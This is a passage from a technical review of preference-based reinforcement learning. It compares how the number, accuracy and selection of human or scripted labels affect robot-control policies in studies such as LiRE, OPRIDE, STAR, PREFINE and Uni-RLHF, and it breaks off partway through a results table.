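Cao and colleagues also derive an error bound that contains a term proportional to $n_{\text{poor}}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where $n_{\text{poor}}$ is the number of demonstrations from weaker policies. $\Delta$ is the learned reward of the strongest policy's best demonstration minus that of the best demonstration from the weaker policies. A tenfold increase in $n_{\text{poor}}$ leaves the term unchanged if $\Delta$ grows by $\beta\ln 10$, or about 16 when $\beta=7$. Lowering $\beta$ also reduces the term, but the method may then copy only one or two demonstrations.

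### Fewer good runs or less data overall

Halving the number of good runs can mean several things. Take a dataset with 100 runs, of which 20 are good:

| Change | Good runs | All runs | High-quality share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Replace 10 good runs with poor ones | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Keep a random half | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Remove 50 poor runs | 20 | 50 | 40% |

Comparing only the first two rows doesn't show whether the policy got worse because of fewer good runs or more poor ones. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the poor runs, because both datasets have 10 good ones. Under the $1/q$ argument, these two datasets have the same guarantee if the number of labels grows with the number of runs, but a real algorithm may learn from the additional poor runs or copy them.

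Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this comparison by varying both the number of demonstrations and their error rate. Their method, BRIDGE, starts offline by cloning an expert. It then discards candidate policies whose behaviour differs too much from the clone's, and collects preferences online to choose among the rest. In a small grid world, they replaced each expert action with a random one with a probability of 0%, 10% or 20%. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies that remained before any preferences, averaged over 100 runs:

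| Demonstrations | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

More data narrowed the search considerably when the demonstrations were clean. With 10% noise, the search stopped narrowing after 80 demonstrations, and with 20% noise it never narrowed much. Each run has 10 steps, so 80 clean demonstrations contain 800 expert actions. A thousand demonstrations with 10% noise contain about 9,000 unaltered expert actions, yet they left more than twice as many candidates. Since the noisy set had more good data, the errors must have caused the difference. A plausible reason is that the cloned policy learns the noise as part of the behaviour, and more demonstrations only help it estimate that noise more accurately.

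These percentages are not policy scores, and fewer candidates are better only if a good policy remains among them. In a separate test with a simulated two-joint arm, Macuglia and colleagues found that overly strict filtering removed the near-optimal candidates and made the result worse. More demonstrations improved performance in that task. Their theory also predicts an improvement, with a bound on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds of preferences that contains the term

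$$\sqrt{T\,\log(1+T/n)}$$

for $n$ demonstrations. With 200 rounds, this term falls by a factor of about four between 10 and 1,000 demonstrations. The proof assumes that an expert produced all of them, however, so it doesn't promise the same benefit from noisy ones.

Cao and colleagues tested PAIL on Walker2D with different numbers of medium-quality demonstrations. Performance improved up to about 10 demonstrations and then levelled off. Together with the sharp drop for low-quality demonstrations on the same task, this suggests that quality limited PAIL more than quantity did, at least once it had 10 demonstrations and could practise.

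### Many safe runs and few unsafe ones

Bad behaviour is sometimes scarce in the recorded data. For example, a company with a fleet of self-driving cars may have many hours of safe driving on record and very few accidents. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) study this case in *PREFINE*, without online learning. They start with a policy cloned from high-reward runs, whether or not those runs were safe, and then adjust it using 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones.

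PREFINE compares actions at individual states rather than whole runs. At each state in a safe run, it samples an action from the current policy and trains the policy to prefer the recorded action, with an added likelihood term. At each state in an unsafe run, it trains the policy to prefer the sampled action. Every training batch draws equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, so each unsafe run appears about five times as often as each safe run. This compensates for having fewer unsafe runs, but it can't add kinds of danger that the 20 runs don't contain.

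The label assigned to the sampled action may be wrong. Verma and colleagues measured how often the assumed preferences contradicted the actual safety costs. Over the first 200,000 training steps, the rate fell from about 70% to 62% on HalfCheetah and from 54% to 38% on Walker2D. They rely on the likelihood term to limit the effect of wrong labels, and in their ablation the policy's reward collapses without it.

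The table gives average rewards and costs on seven Safety Gym tasks and five Bullet Gym tasks. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Policy | Safety Gym reward | Safety Gym cost | Bullet Gym reward | Bullet Gym cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.83 | 6.71 | 0.93 | 4.17 |
| Cloning the safe runs | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Preferences without a likelihood term | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.34 |
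| PREFINE | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

PREFINE made the policies much safer, but rewards fell by about a fifth on Safety Gym and a third on Bullet Gym, so the claim that it retains expert-level performance is too strong. It did much better than cloning the safe runs on Safety Gym, but no better on Bullet Gym. Even the Safety Gym result doesn't show how much the unsafe runs helped, because PREFINE also started from a policy already trained on other high-reward recordings.

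Verma and colleagues tried several dataset sizes and kept the smallest that consistently worked. On the Ant and Walker2D tasks, reward and safety stayed roughly stable as they varied the number of safe or unsafe runs. Li and colleagues used a simpler method, deleting every unsafe step from the recordings and running ATAC or PSPI on the rest. In preliminary tests, the resulting policies performed about as well as the best specialised safety algorithms and were mostly safe, except in tasks that involve moving in a circle. With this method, someone must identify each unsafe step, whereas PREFINE needs only a label for the whole run.

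## Experiments that vary the number and accuracy of labels

To measure how the number and accuracy of labels affect the policy, researchers keep the recordings fixed and generate the labels with a program, which can produce any number of them at a known error rate. In these tests, policies trained with a few hundred correct labels performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. In one easy maze, as few as 10 labels were enough. The results depended heavily on which segments the program compared and how the reward network was trained.

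### How a program labels segments

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical design. A program adds up the true reward in each of two 25-step segments from Meta-World and labels the one with the larger total as preferred. Each step earns between 0 and 10, so a total can reach 250, and the program labels the pair a tie if the totals differ by less than 12.5. For example, a segment totaling 140 is preferred to one totaling 120 but ties with one totaling 130.

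The experiments imitate labeling mistakes by reversing each clear preference with probability $p$. They also turn each tie into a preference, with probability $p/2$ for each of the two segments. At $p=0.3$, 30% of the clear preferences are wrong and 30% of the ties become arbitrary preferences.

If two training runs use the same recordings and algorithm and differ only in $p$, any difference in their results beyond chance must come from the flipped labels. But random flips leave out the human errors described earlier, which cluster on close comparisons or reflect a shared bias. They also leave out inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

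Two label sets with the same error rate can therefore be very different. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a fifth of the comparisons between a success and a complete failure are wrong. If the labeller instead guesses on the closest 40% of pairs and judges the rest correctly, the error rate is still 20%, but every comparison between a success and a complete failure is right. The learner can still tell good behaviour from bad, and loses only the fine distinctions. The labels that Xu and colleagues drew from Bradley-Terry probabilities are closer to this second pattern, since a gap of 0.5 produces an error 38% of the time and a gap of 3 only 5% of the time.

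LiRE, the method that Choi and colleagues propose, did better when they lowered the tie threshold, because smaller differences then produced a preference instead of a tie. A program can detect a difference of one point in 250, but a person watching two clips probably can't, so a very low threshold makes scripted labels more informative than human ones.

### Ranked lists from ordinary comparisons

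LiRE collects the usual preferences between two segments but uses them to build a ranked list. The labeller compares each new segment with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where the segment belongs, and so on until its place is clear. If the labeller declares a tie, the new segment joins the group it was compared with. The method then trains the reward network on every pair in the list, including pairs that nobody compared. This assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if C beats B and B beats A, C also beats A.

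With 500 answers, the usual approach compares 1,000 different segments and gets 500 labelled pairs. LiRE, which starts a new list after every 100 answers, ranks only about 240 segments but gets about 5,700 pairs. Using fewer segments with more labelled pairs per segment also helped CPL on most tasks.

LiRE also changes the preference formula. Instead of the exponential in the Bradley-Terry model, it uses the totals themselves, which the network keeps positive:

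$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma^1)}{\hat R(\sigma^1)+\hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C equally often. The Bradley-Terry model puts a gap of about 1.1 between A and B, and the same gap between B and C. The linear formula gives them totals of 9, 3 and 1, so the gap between A and B is three times as large as the gap between B and C. The larger gap at the top helps the policy distinguish excellent behaviour from good behaviour.

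Choi and colleagues recorded the experience of agents that were still learning, usually until the agents succeeded about half the time. They checked that wrong rewards gave poor policies on these recordings, so the survival instinct can't explain a high score. These are success rates in per cent, averaged over six training runs with implicit Q-learning:

| Task | Zero reward | True reward | Single-step network, 1,000 labels | LiRE, 200 labels | LiRE, 500 labels | LiRE, 1,000 labels |
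|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 12.1 | 88.3 | 9.3 | 36.6 | 67.2 | 83.1 |
| The same, with a wall | 1.7 | 56.3 | 0.6 | 53.3 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| Box Close | 0.5 | 93.4 | 17.1 | 60.3 | 51.5 | 89.1 |
| Dial Turn | 16.1 | 75.4 | 59.1 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| Sweep | 0.2 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Sweep Into | 24.7 | 78.8 | 26.1 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 57.7 |
| Drawer Open | 25.7 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
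| Lever Pull | 1.3 | 98.5 | 50.9 | 81.5 | 95.7 | 99.5 |
| Average | 10.3 | 86.1 | 43.8 | 66.1 | 74.8 | 82.9 |

Having fewer labels hurts some tasks much more than others. Cutting LiRE from 1,000 labels to 200 made no clear difference on Drawer Open, Dial Turn or Sweep, but it more than halved the success rate on Button Press Topdown. The average success rate fell gradually. The dip on Box Close at 500 labels is probably due to chance, since the standard deviations there are around 20 points.

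The single-step network with ordinary pairs hardly benefited from more labels. Its average was 40.4 with 500 labels and 43.8 with 1,000, and on both button tasks and Sweep Into it did about as badly as a policy trained with zero reward. Longer training helped it much more than extra labels did. These averages are for 500 labels:

| Reward model | 300 passes through the data | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
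| Ordinary pairs, exponential formula | 40.4 | 56.7 |
| Ranked lists, exponential formula | 45.9 | 74.6 |
| Ranked lists, linear formula | 74.8 | 81.0 |

After 300 training passes, most of LiRE's advantage seems to come from the linear formula. After 5,000, ranking accounts for 18 points of its 24-point advantage and the formula for 6. The main comparison therefore made the baseline look worse than necessary, but ranked lists are clearly better even with longer training. Longer lists also helped. On Lever Pull, LiRE succeeded 70% of the time with lists built from 10 answers, 96% with lists built from 100, and 99% with a single list built from all 500.

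### What flipped answers do to a list

When segments are ranked, one wrong answer can produce many wrong pairs, so mistakes might seem more harmful. For example, a new segment may be better than all seven in a list correctly ordered from worst to best. If the labeller answers correctly, the method compares it with the fourth, the sixth and then the seventh. If only the last answer is wrong, the new segment ends up just below the seventh, and one of the seven new pairs is wrong. If only the first answer is wrong, it ends up just below the fourth, and four pairs are wrong.

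The average error rate does not rise, though. With 20% random flips, the new segment ends up on the wrong side of an average of 1.4 of the other seven, or 20%. For a segment that belongs between the third and fourth, the average is 0.8, or 11%. Three answers have produced seven labels that are no less accurate than the answers. In a real list, earlier misplacements also disrupt later searches, and because the errors come in clusters, they average out less well than independent ones.

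Choi and colleagues compared LiRE with ordinary pairs at label flip rates from 0 to 0.3, using the linear formula for both. As the flip rate rose, LiRE's success rate dropped less than that of ordinary pairs. On Lever Pull, LiRE with 30% of labels flipped still beat ordinary pairs with none flipped. In the main test with 500 labels, the success rate on this task was 70.2% with ordinary pairs and 95.7% with LiRE. If the noise test used the same settings, flipping 30% of the labels lowered LiRE's success rate on Lever Pull by at most about 25 points.

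Errors concentrated on similar segments should harm a ranked list less than random flips do. The search usually starts by comparing the new segment with one of very different quality, where a person would rarely make a mistake, and ends with close neighbours, where a mistake affects few pairs. The flips in this test were as likely in the first comparison as in the last, so in this respect the test is harsher than human labelling would be.

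Choi and colleagues did not directly test whether a small accurate set of labels beats a large noisy one, but the flip-rate correction allows a rough estimate. With 20% of answers flipped, 500 answers carry about as much information as 180 correct ones, at least for evenly matched pairs. LiRE averaged 66.1 with 200 correct answers and 74.8 with 500, so by this estimate flipping 20% of the 500 would lower its average by around 9 points. The single-step network improved so little between 500 and 1,000 labels that buying more labels of any accuracy looks like a poor use of money.

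### Choosing pairs that tell the reward models apart

When labels are expensive, a method can choose the most informative pairs to label. Shin and colleagues trained several reward networks on the same labels from different random starting points. If a fraction $p$ of the networks rates the first segment in a pair higher, their disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when they split evenly. The method requests a label for the pair with the most disagreement, retrains the networks and repeats.

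They also tried information gain, which measures how much a label would reduce the uncertainty about the reward. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks give the first segment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being preferred, the gain is 0.71 bits. If they give it 0.51 and 0.49, the gain is almost zero, because both predictions are nearly even. The disagreement score is 0.25 in both cases, so choosing pairs by disagreement can waste a label on two segments that are almost the same.

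To get several opinions more cheaply, they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network. All the labels came from the true reward, and the scores use the same scale as before, with 0 for random actions and 100 for the true reward:

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
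| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Kitchen, complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Choosing pairs on which separate networks disagreed scored about 15 points higher than choosing pairs at random in both mazes. The small maze needed only 10 labels, five for random pairs and five for chosen pairs. The labels did matter there, because a constant reward would have scored about 13. Shin and colleagues write that disagreement beat random choice on all five of their main tasks, but random choice did better on the traffic task. The kitchen scores look dramatic only because the true reward produced an average return of 0.3. All of these figures are averages of only three training runs.

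Selecting by disagreement can also make results worse. When Choi and colleagues used it to choose segments for LiRE's lists, success rose on Sweep Into and Lever Pull but fell on Button Press Topdown. They suspect that it picked too many similar segments that are hard to tell apart. The problem could be worse with human labellers. In the earlier example, where the labeller guesses on the closest 40% of pairs, random selection gives a 20% error rate, but a method that chose only those pairs would give a 50% error rate, and the labels would carry no information.

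### Choosing pairs that matter to the policy

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPRIDE* that comparisons should not be chosen by how much the reward networks disagree. For example, two actions might lead to a dead end and have very uncertain rewards, while two others lead somewhere much better. The networks would disagree most about the first two, but comparing them is pointless because a good policy would take neither.

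Their method therefore trains a value function for each reward network and looks for disagreement about values. For value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, it picks the pair of segments that maximises

$$\big|\,(V_i(\sigma^1)-V_j(\sigma^1))-(V_i(\sigma^2)-V_j(\sigma^2))\,\big|$$

If $V_i$ gives the segments 8 and 3 while $V_j$ gives them 4 and 6, the result is 7. The two value functions rank the segments differently, so a label would show which function to trust. If $V_j$ gave them 6 and 1 instead, the result would be 0, because both functions would score the first segment 5 points higher than the second.

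The other part of OPRIDE is meant to stop the policy from exploiting reward errors. It lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of each training batch where the value functions disagree most. A next state worth 10 then adds 7 to the value estimate instead of 9.9. This makes the estimate more pessimistic when the next state's value is positive, but more optimistic when it is negative.

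Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE with 10 labels on 24 Meta-World tasks. Only 5% of the recorded runs came from a scripted expert policy with added noise, and the rest came from that policy taking a random action 80% of the time. OPRIDE's average normalised return was 61.3. Information Directed Reward Learning, an earlier method for choosing informative comparisons, averaged 52.5, the Preference Transformer 35.6, and the disagreement method of Shin and colleagues 32.9. On six tasks with a simulated ant in a maze, OPRIDE's lead over Information Directed Reward Learning was smaller, at 56.8 to 52.8.

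To see which part of OPRIDE mattered, they tested combinations on seven of the Meta-World tasks. These are the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 45.8 |
| With the adjusted discount and random pairs | 58.1 |
| With the adjusted discount and reward disagreement | 56.8 |
| With the adjusted discount and value disagreement (OPRIDE) | 83.5 |

The adjusted discount added about 12 points, and the choice of pairs added another 25. Almost two thirds of those 25 points came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping, where random pairs scored 13.8 and 28.7 and OPRIDE scored close to 79 on both. Choosing pairs by reward disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, unlike in the mazes of Shin and colleagues. One possible reason is that these recordings consist mostly of near-random behaviour, so the networks' predictions can differ on many irrelevant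 rewards.

Yang and colleagues also claim that lowering the discount works much better than penalising the reward, but their evidence for this is weak. The scores they list for penalising the reward are identical to those of a baseline that chose its pairs at random. The two methods therefore seem to differ in how they choose pairs as well as in the penalty.

### How few labels are enough

The same study varied the number of labels on four tasks. The zero-reward column comes from a separate test with the same offline algorithm.

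| Task | Zero reward | 10 labels | 20 labels | 30 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 38.1 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| Coffee Push | 7.6 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

Reducing the number of labels from 100 to 30 barely lowered scores. Below 30, scores fell abruptly on Hammer and Push, by about 25 points between 20 labels and 10, but only slightly on Disassemble. On Coffee Push, 10 labels were enough. On Push, 10 labels were no better than no reward at all, so that score is little evidence about preference learning.

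Yang and colleagues also list results for a single label, which range from 1.2 on Push to 13.2 on Hammer. That column is marked as behaviour cloning, so the learning method changed along with the number of labels. Offline learning with zero reward scored 57.5 on Push, so much of the apparent drop between 10 labels and 1 must come from the switch to cloning.

Thirty labels may not be enough in general, since LiRE was still improving between 500 and 1,000 labels on Box Close and both button tasks. The two studies also used different recordings, and Yang and colleagues report normalised return while Choi and colleagues report success. These measures can differ because a robot arm can collect a good deal of reward for approaching an object without completing the task.

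### Getting more from a small set

A reward network can memorise a small set of labels and become far too confident. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because it always falls a little further when the gap between two segments grows. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, a method from 2025, limit the gap by training the network to give the preferred segment a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The loss for a pair is then lowest when

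$$\hat R(\sigma^+)-\hat R(\sigma^-)=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The best gap is 4.6 with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 2.2 with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Raising $\varepsilon$ shrinks the gap, whereas the flip-rate correction enlarges the estimated gap. Even $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives little protection against a wrong label. If the network is 95% sure of the correct order and the label contradicts it, the push towards the wrong order falls only from 0.95 to 0.85.

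STAR also trains a second, cautious value function only on stored actions, and keeps the policy close to actions that score well under it. Bai and colleagues tested STAR with scripted labels, removing each part in turn. The agents could practise in the simulator, so the results apply only indirectly to offline learning.

| Task | Labels | STAR | Without the limited gap | Without the cautious values | Without both |
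|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (return) | 100 | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (% success) | 100 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| Sweep Into (% success) | 4,000 | 81.2 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 41.6 |

Both parts helped on every task, and the cautious values helped more. On Cheetah Run, STAR overestimated the value of its policy by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods. The best $\varepsilon$ was larger for tasks with few labels than for tasks with many, as one would expect if the limited gap prevents memorisation.

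STAR's advantage was much smaller in offline tests, which used human labels from Kim and colleagues. STAR averaged 58.7 on the ant mazes and 91.5 on locomotion, while DTR, the method of Tu and colleagues, averaged 55.9 and 88.7. STAR's scores were therefore 5% and 3% higher, far below the 29.7% improvement that Bai and colleagues claim for offline learning. On robot-arm tasks, STAR scored slightly lower than Inverse Preference Learning.

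Another way to supplement a small set of labels is to have the reward network label more pairs and add these pseudo-labels to the training data, but the network then learns from its own mistakes. Keeping only confident predictions reduces the number of errors. If the network labels 80% of all pairs correctly, but 95% of those it is confident about, 1,000 unfiltered pseudo-labels contain 200 errors, while 400 filtered ones contain 20. However, the network learns very little from pairs it already predicts confidently. The remaining errors are also confident predictions, so training on them reinforces the network's existing biases, unlike training on randomly flipped labels.

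Bai and colleagues report discouraging results for SURF, an online method that uses pseudo-labels and also trains on cropped segments. SURF averaged 0.43 over six tasks, on a scale where an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. PEBBLE, the earlier method that SURF builds on, averaged 0.53 without pseudo-labels. Bai and colleagues were comparing both with their own method, so they had little reason to tune either carefully.

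CLARIFY tries to make ambiguous comparisons more useful. According to Yang and colleagues, it refines the representations of trajectories so that preferences in noisy comparisons are easier to interpret. It does this through contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and different items far apart. This addresses errors on similar segments more directly than STAR's limited gap, because STAR applies the same $\varepsilon$ to every clear preference, however alike the two segments are.

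## Tests with human labels

Human labels differ from scripted ones because people make mistakes and may judge by a standard other than the simulator's reward. Policies trained on human labels have often scored about as well as those trained on scripted labels, even where the two kinds of label frequently differed. However, most of this evidence comes from a few sets of labels, some of them made by very few people.

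### Six people and a maze

Shin and colleagues ran a pilot study in 2023 in which six participants taught the simulated robot a goal location in the larger maze. Each participant compared 100 random pairs of clips. Retraining the reward networks between questions would have kept participants waiting too long, so the method selected from these labelled pairs afterwards. Each policy learned from only 15 labels and was scored by its return under the maze's true reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 134.6, and random actions scored 44.8.

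With all 600 answers pooled, 15 labels chosen by disagreement gave a score of 122.6, and 15 chosen at random gave 122.5. This difference is negligible, although Shin and colleagues call disagreement the best method. For individual participants, random labels did slightly better, averaging 119.8 against 117.3. The highest score, 123.2, came from one participant's random labels.

On the scale where random actions score 0 and the true reward scores 100, 122.6 becomes 87. Scripted labels chosen by disagreement had led to a score of 86 in the same maze, also with 15 labels, so human mistakes did not visibly lower the score, though the task was easy to judge. All six participants also taught the robot to orbit the open maze, but Shin and colleagues show this only as plotted paths.

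### The Preference Transformer labels

Kim and colleagues labelled their own data for the Preference Transformer, a reward model that weights the steps of a segment. The labellers were experts who knew robotics and the tasks well. They watched a pair of three-second clips and chose the better one or declared a tie. For Hopper and Walker2D, they labelled 100 pairs from each medium-expert set and 500 from each medium-replay set. They labelled 100 or 1,000 pairs for the ant mazes and 100 or 500 for the robot-arm tasks.

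The labellers followed written instructions. For Hopper and Walker2D, they were to favour robots that moved as far to the right as possible without wasting energy, but to mark down a clip for an unsteady landing or an abnormal walk even if the robot had travelled further. In close cases, they were to choose the robot that had travelled further. For the ant, they were to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other clip.

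Kim and colleagues also had a program label pairs by total reward, and found that it often disagreed with the people. In one example, the program preferred an ant that was closer to the goal, although the ant was upside down. These are the average scores with each kind of label, using implicit Q-learning throughout:

| Tasks | Single-step network, scripted | Single-step network, human | Preference Transformer, scripted | Preference Transformer, human |
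|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2D | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm (% success) | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

Human labels lowered the single-step network's scores more than the transformer's. About three quarters of the single-step network's drop on locomotion tasks came from Hopper medium-replay, where its score fell from 62.8 to 11.6. The transformer's average maze score held steady with human labels, but its score rose from 23.1 to 42.4 on one of the large-maze datasets and fell from 44.5 to 19.6 on the other.

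The locomotion comparison favours the scripted labels, because the reward that produces them also scores the policy. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the maze policies by eye, without knowing which reward model had produced which run. They preferred the transformer's policies to those of both rival reward models. This tests more directly whether a policy does what its labellers wanted, but the judges were again the authors, and they skipped pairs in which both robots failed.

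### Contrastive Preference Learning on the same labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL, their direct method, on the locomotion labels. CPL works best with many comparisons per segment, so they first trained a classifier on the human labels to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label the recordings densely. The results therefore depend on the classifier as well as on CPL.

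| Dataset | Human labels | Single-step reward | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL scored much higher than the transformer on Hopper medium-expert and much lower on Walker2D medium-replay. The other two differences are small. Kim and colleagues reported different scores for the transformer, 69.0 on Hopper medium-expert and 71.3 on Walker2D medium-replay, but both large differences remain if those scores are used instead.

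Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker2D medium-replay labels may not follow the regret-based model. The researchers who developed the Preference Transformer said that one person had labelled that set using rules planned in advance. However, the published instructions give the same Walker2D rules for the medium-expert set, where CPL scored 109.2, and almost identical rules for Hopper. Rules alone therefore can't explain the failure, although the person who labelled the medium-replay set may have applied them differently.

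The rules also resemble regret more than distance travelled. A robot that lunges forward and is about to fall has covered ground, but its actions are causing the fall, and both regret and the rules penalize that. If the robot was already falling when the clip began and did the best it could from there, its regret is zero, but the rules still penalize it.

The recordings could also explain CPL's low score. CPL may have done well on the medium-expert sets by copying their expert half, as DPPO seems to have done. The human labels were usable, since a reward network that adds up single-step rewards scored 71.6 with them. Running CPL on the same Walker2D recordings with scripted regret labels would help decide between the explanations. If it still scored around 48, that would suggest the human labels did not cause the low score.

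### Whether people judge by return or regret

The delivery-van study by Knox and colleagues is still the most direct human evidence for the regret-based model because it measured how well each model predicted people's answers, while the robot experiments mainly measure the resulting policies. Its prediction errors correspond to a typical probability for people's actual answers of 54% under the return-based model and 57% under the regret-based model, so both models left much of what people chose unexplained.

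Labellers for Hopper and Walker2D had written rules about what to value. These rules may have influenced whether they judged by regret or by return, as training did in experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. CPL's success on Hopper and failure on Walker2D therefore don't show which of the two people naturally use.

### Crowd labels compared with scripted ones

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers read a description of the task and the standards for judging it, then studied five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. Experts also labelled some of the pairs, and the researchers discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on those pairs.

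To check the procedure, Yuan and colleagues had experts label 300 segments from a simulated left turn in traffic. Crowd workers labelled segments from the same task with the description alone, then with the examples added, and finally with the filter as well. Each addition improved accuracy, and with both in place the workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time. The filter removes workers who disagree with experts, so high agreement is partly built into the procedure. The result shows that the workers could apply the experts' standard to this task, but not that the standard was right or that labels for other tasks were equally accurate.

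For the policy tests, Yuan and colleagues kept the recordings fixed and compared crowd labels with scripted labels based on the true reward. These are average scores over nine locomotion datasets, six ant mazes and nine datasets with a simulated hand:

| Tasks and offline algorithm | True reward | Single-step network, scripted | Single-step network, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
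|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, implicit Q-learning | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion, conservative Q-learning | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Locomotion, TD3+BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Ant mazes, implicit Q-learning | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Simulated hand, implicit Q-learning | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |

With implicit Q-learning, replacing scripted labels with crowd labels lowered scores by at most about four points. With TD3+BC, the same change lowered the score by 23 points for the single-step network but raised it by 8 for the transformer, so poor labels can't fully explain the loss. Tu and colleagues later used the same crowd labels and recovered over half of the 23-point loss by standardising the rewards.

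The driving tests are more informative because they measure success directly rather than by the reward used to produce the scripted labels. Averaged over three situations, policies succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with a hand-written reward that combined eight factors. On the left turn, the success rate was 70% with crowd labels and 53% with the hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues report that the crowd-trained policies drove more cautiously and followed the rules better. In the other two situations, the hand-written reward did better than the crowd labels.

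Yuan and colleagues also collected 2,000 crowd labels for each of five Atari games. Training on crowd labels gave a higher average score than training on scripted labels in every game, but the difference was large only in Breakout and Qbert. In Breakout, policies trained on crowd labels scored 33.5, compared with 3.0 for scripted labels and 79.9 for the true reward. They suggest that people notice details that a sum of rewards misses. Each score is an average of only three training runs, so the small differences in the other games could easily be chance.

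### Learning what is possible before learning what is preferred

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use the unlabelled recordings more thoroughly before turning to the labels. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns where different ways of behaving lead. It describes each possible task by a vector $z$ and trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, whose product estimates how often a policy for that task will visit $(s',a')$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

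$$M(s,a;s',a')=F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$$

Visits further in the future count for less. An action's value is the sum of these visits multiplied by their rewards. The method defines $z$ so that this sum becomes a simple product:

$$z=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)],\qquad Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Once $F$ and $B$ are trained, a new task only requires a new $z$, and the policy chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

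Preferences provide no rewards from which to calculate $z$, so FB-PbRL searches for it. It averages $B$ over the steps of each segment to get vectors $b^+$ and $b^-$, then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\cos(z,b^+)-\cos(z,b^-))}}\right]$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose $b^+=(0.8,0.6)$ and $b^-=(0.6,-0.8)$. With $z=(1,0)$, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so the predicted probability of the label is 0.55. With $z=(0,1)$, they are 0.6 and −0.8, and the probability rises to 0.80. The label therefore turns $z$ towards the second direction. Since two cosines can differ by at most 2, the probability can never exceed 0.88, which may help stop the method from becoming too confident about a wrong label.

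Yang and colleagues say that the method needs no reward model, but their derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the outputs of $B$. Searching for $z$ is then close to fitting a small linear reward. This helps in practice because a few labels have to determine only a few hundred numbers instead of a whole network. A second stage adjusts $F$ and $B$ together with $z$. On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, this stage raised the average return from 663 to 847 with 2,000 scripted labels, while the best earlier preference method scored 631.

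The tests with human labels covered the hand's pen task, scored by return, and a robot arm pressing a button, scored by success rate. LiRE is the method that learns from ranked lists.

| Dataset | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human demonstrations | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
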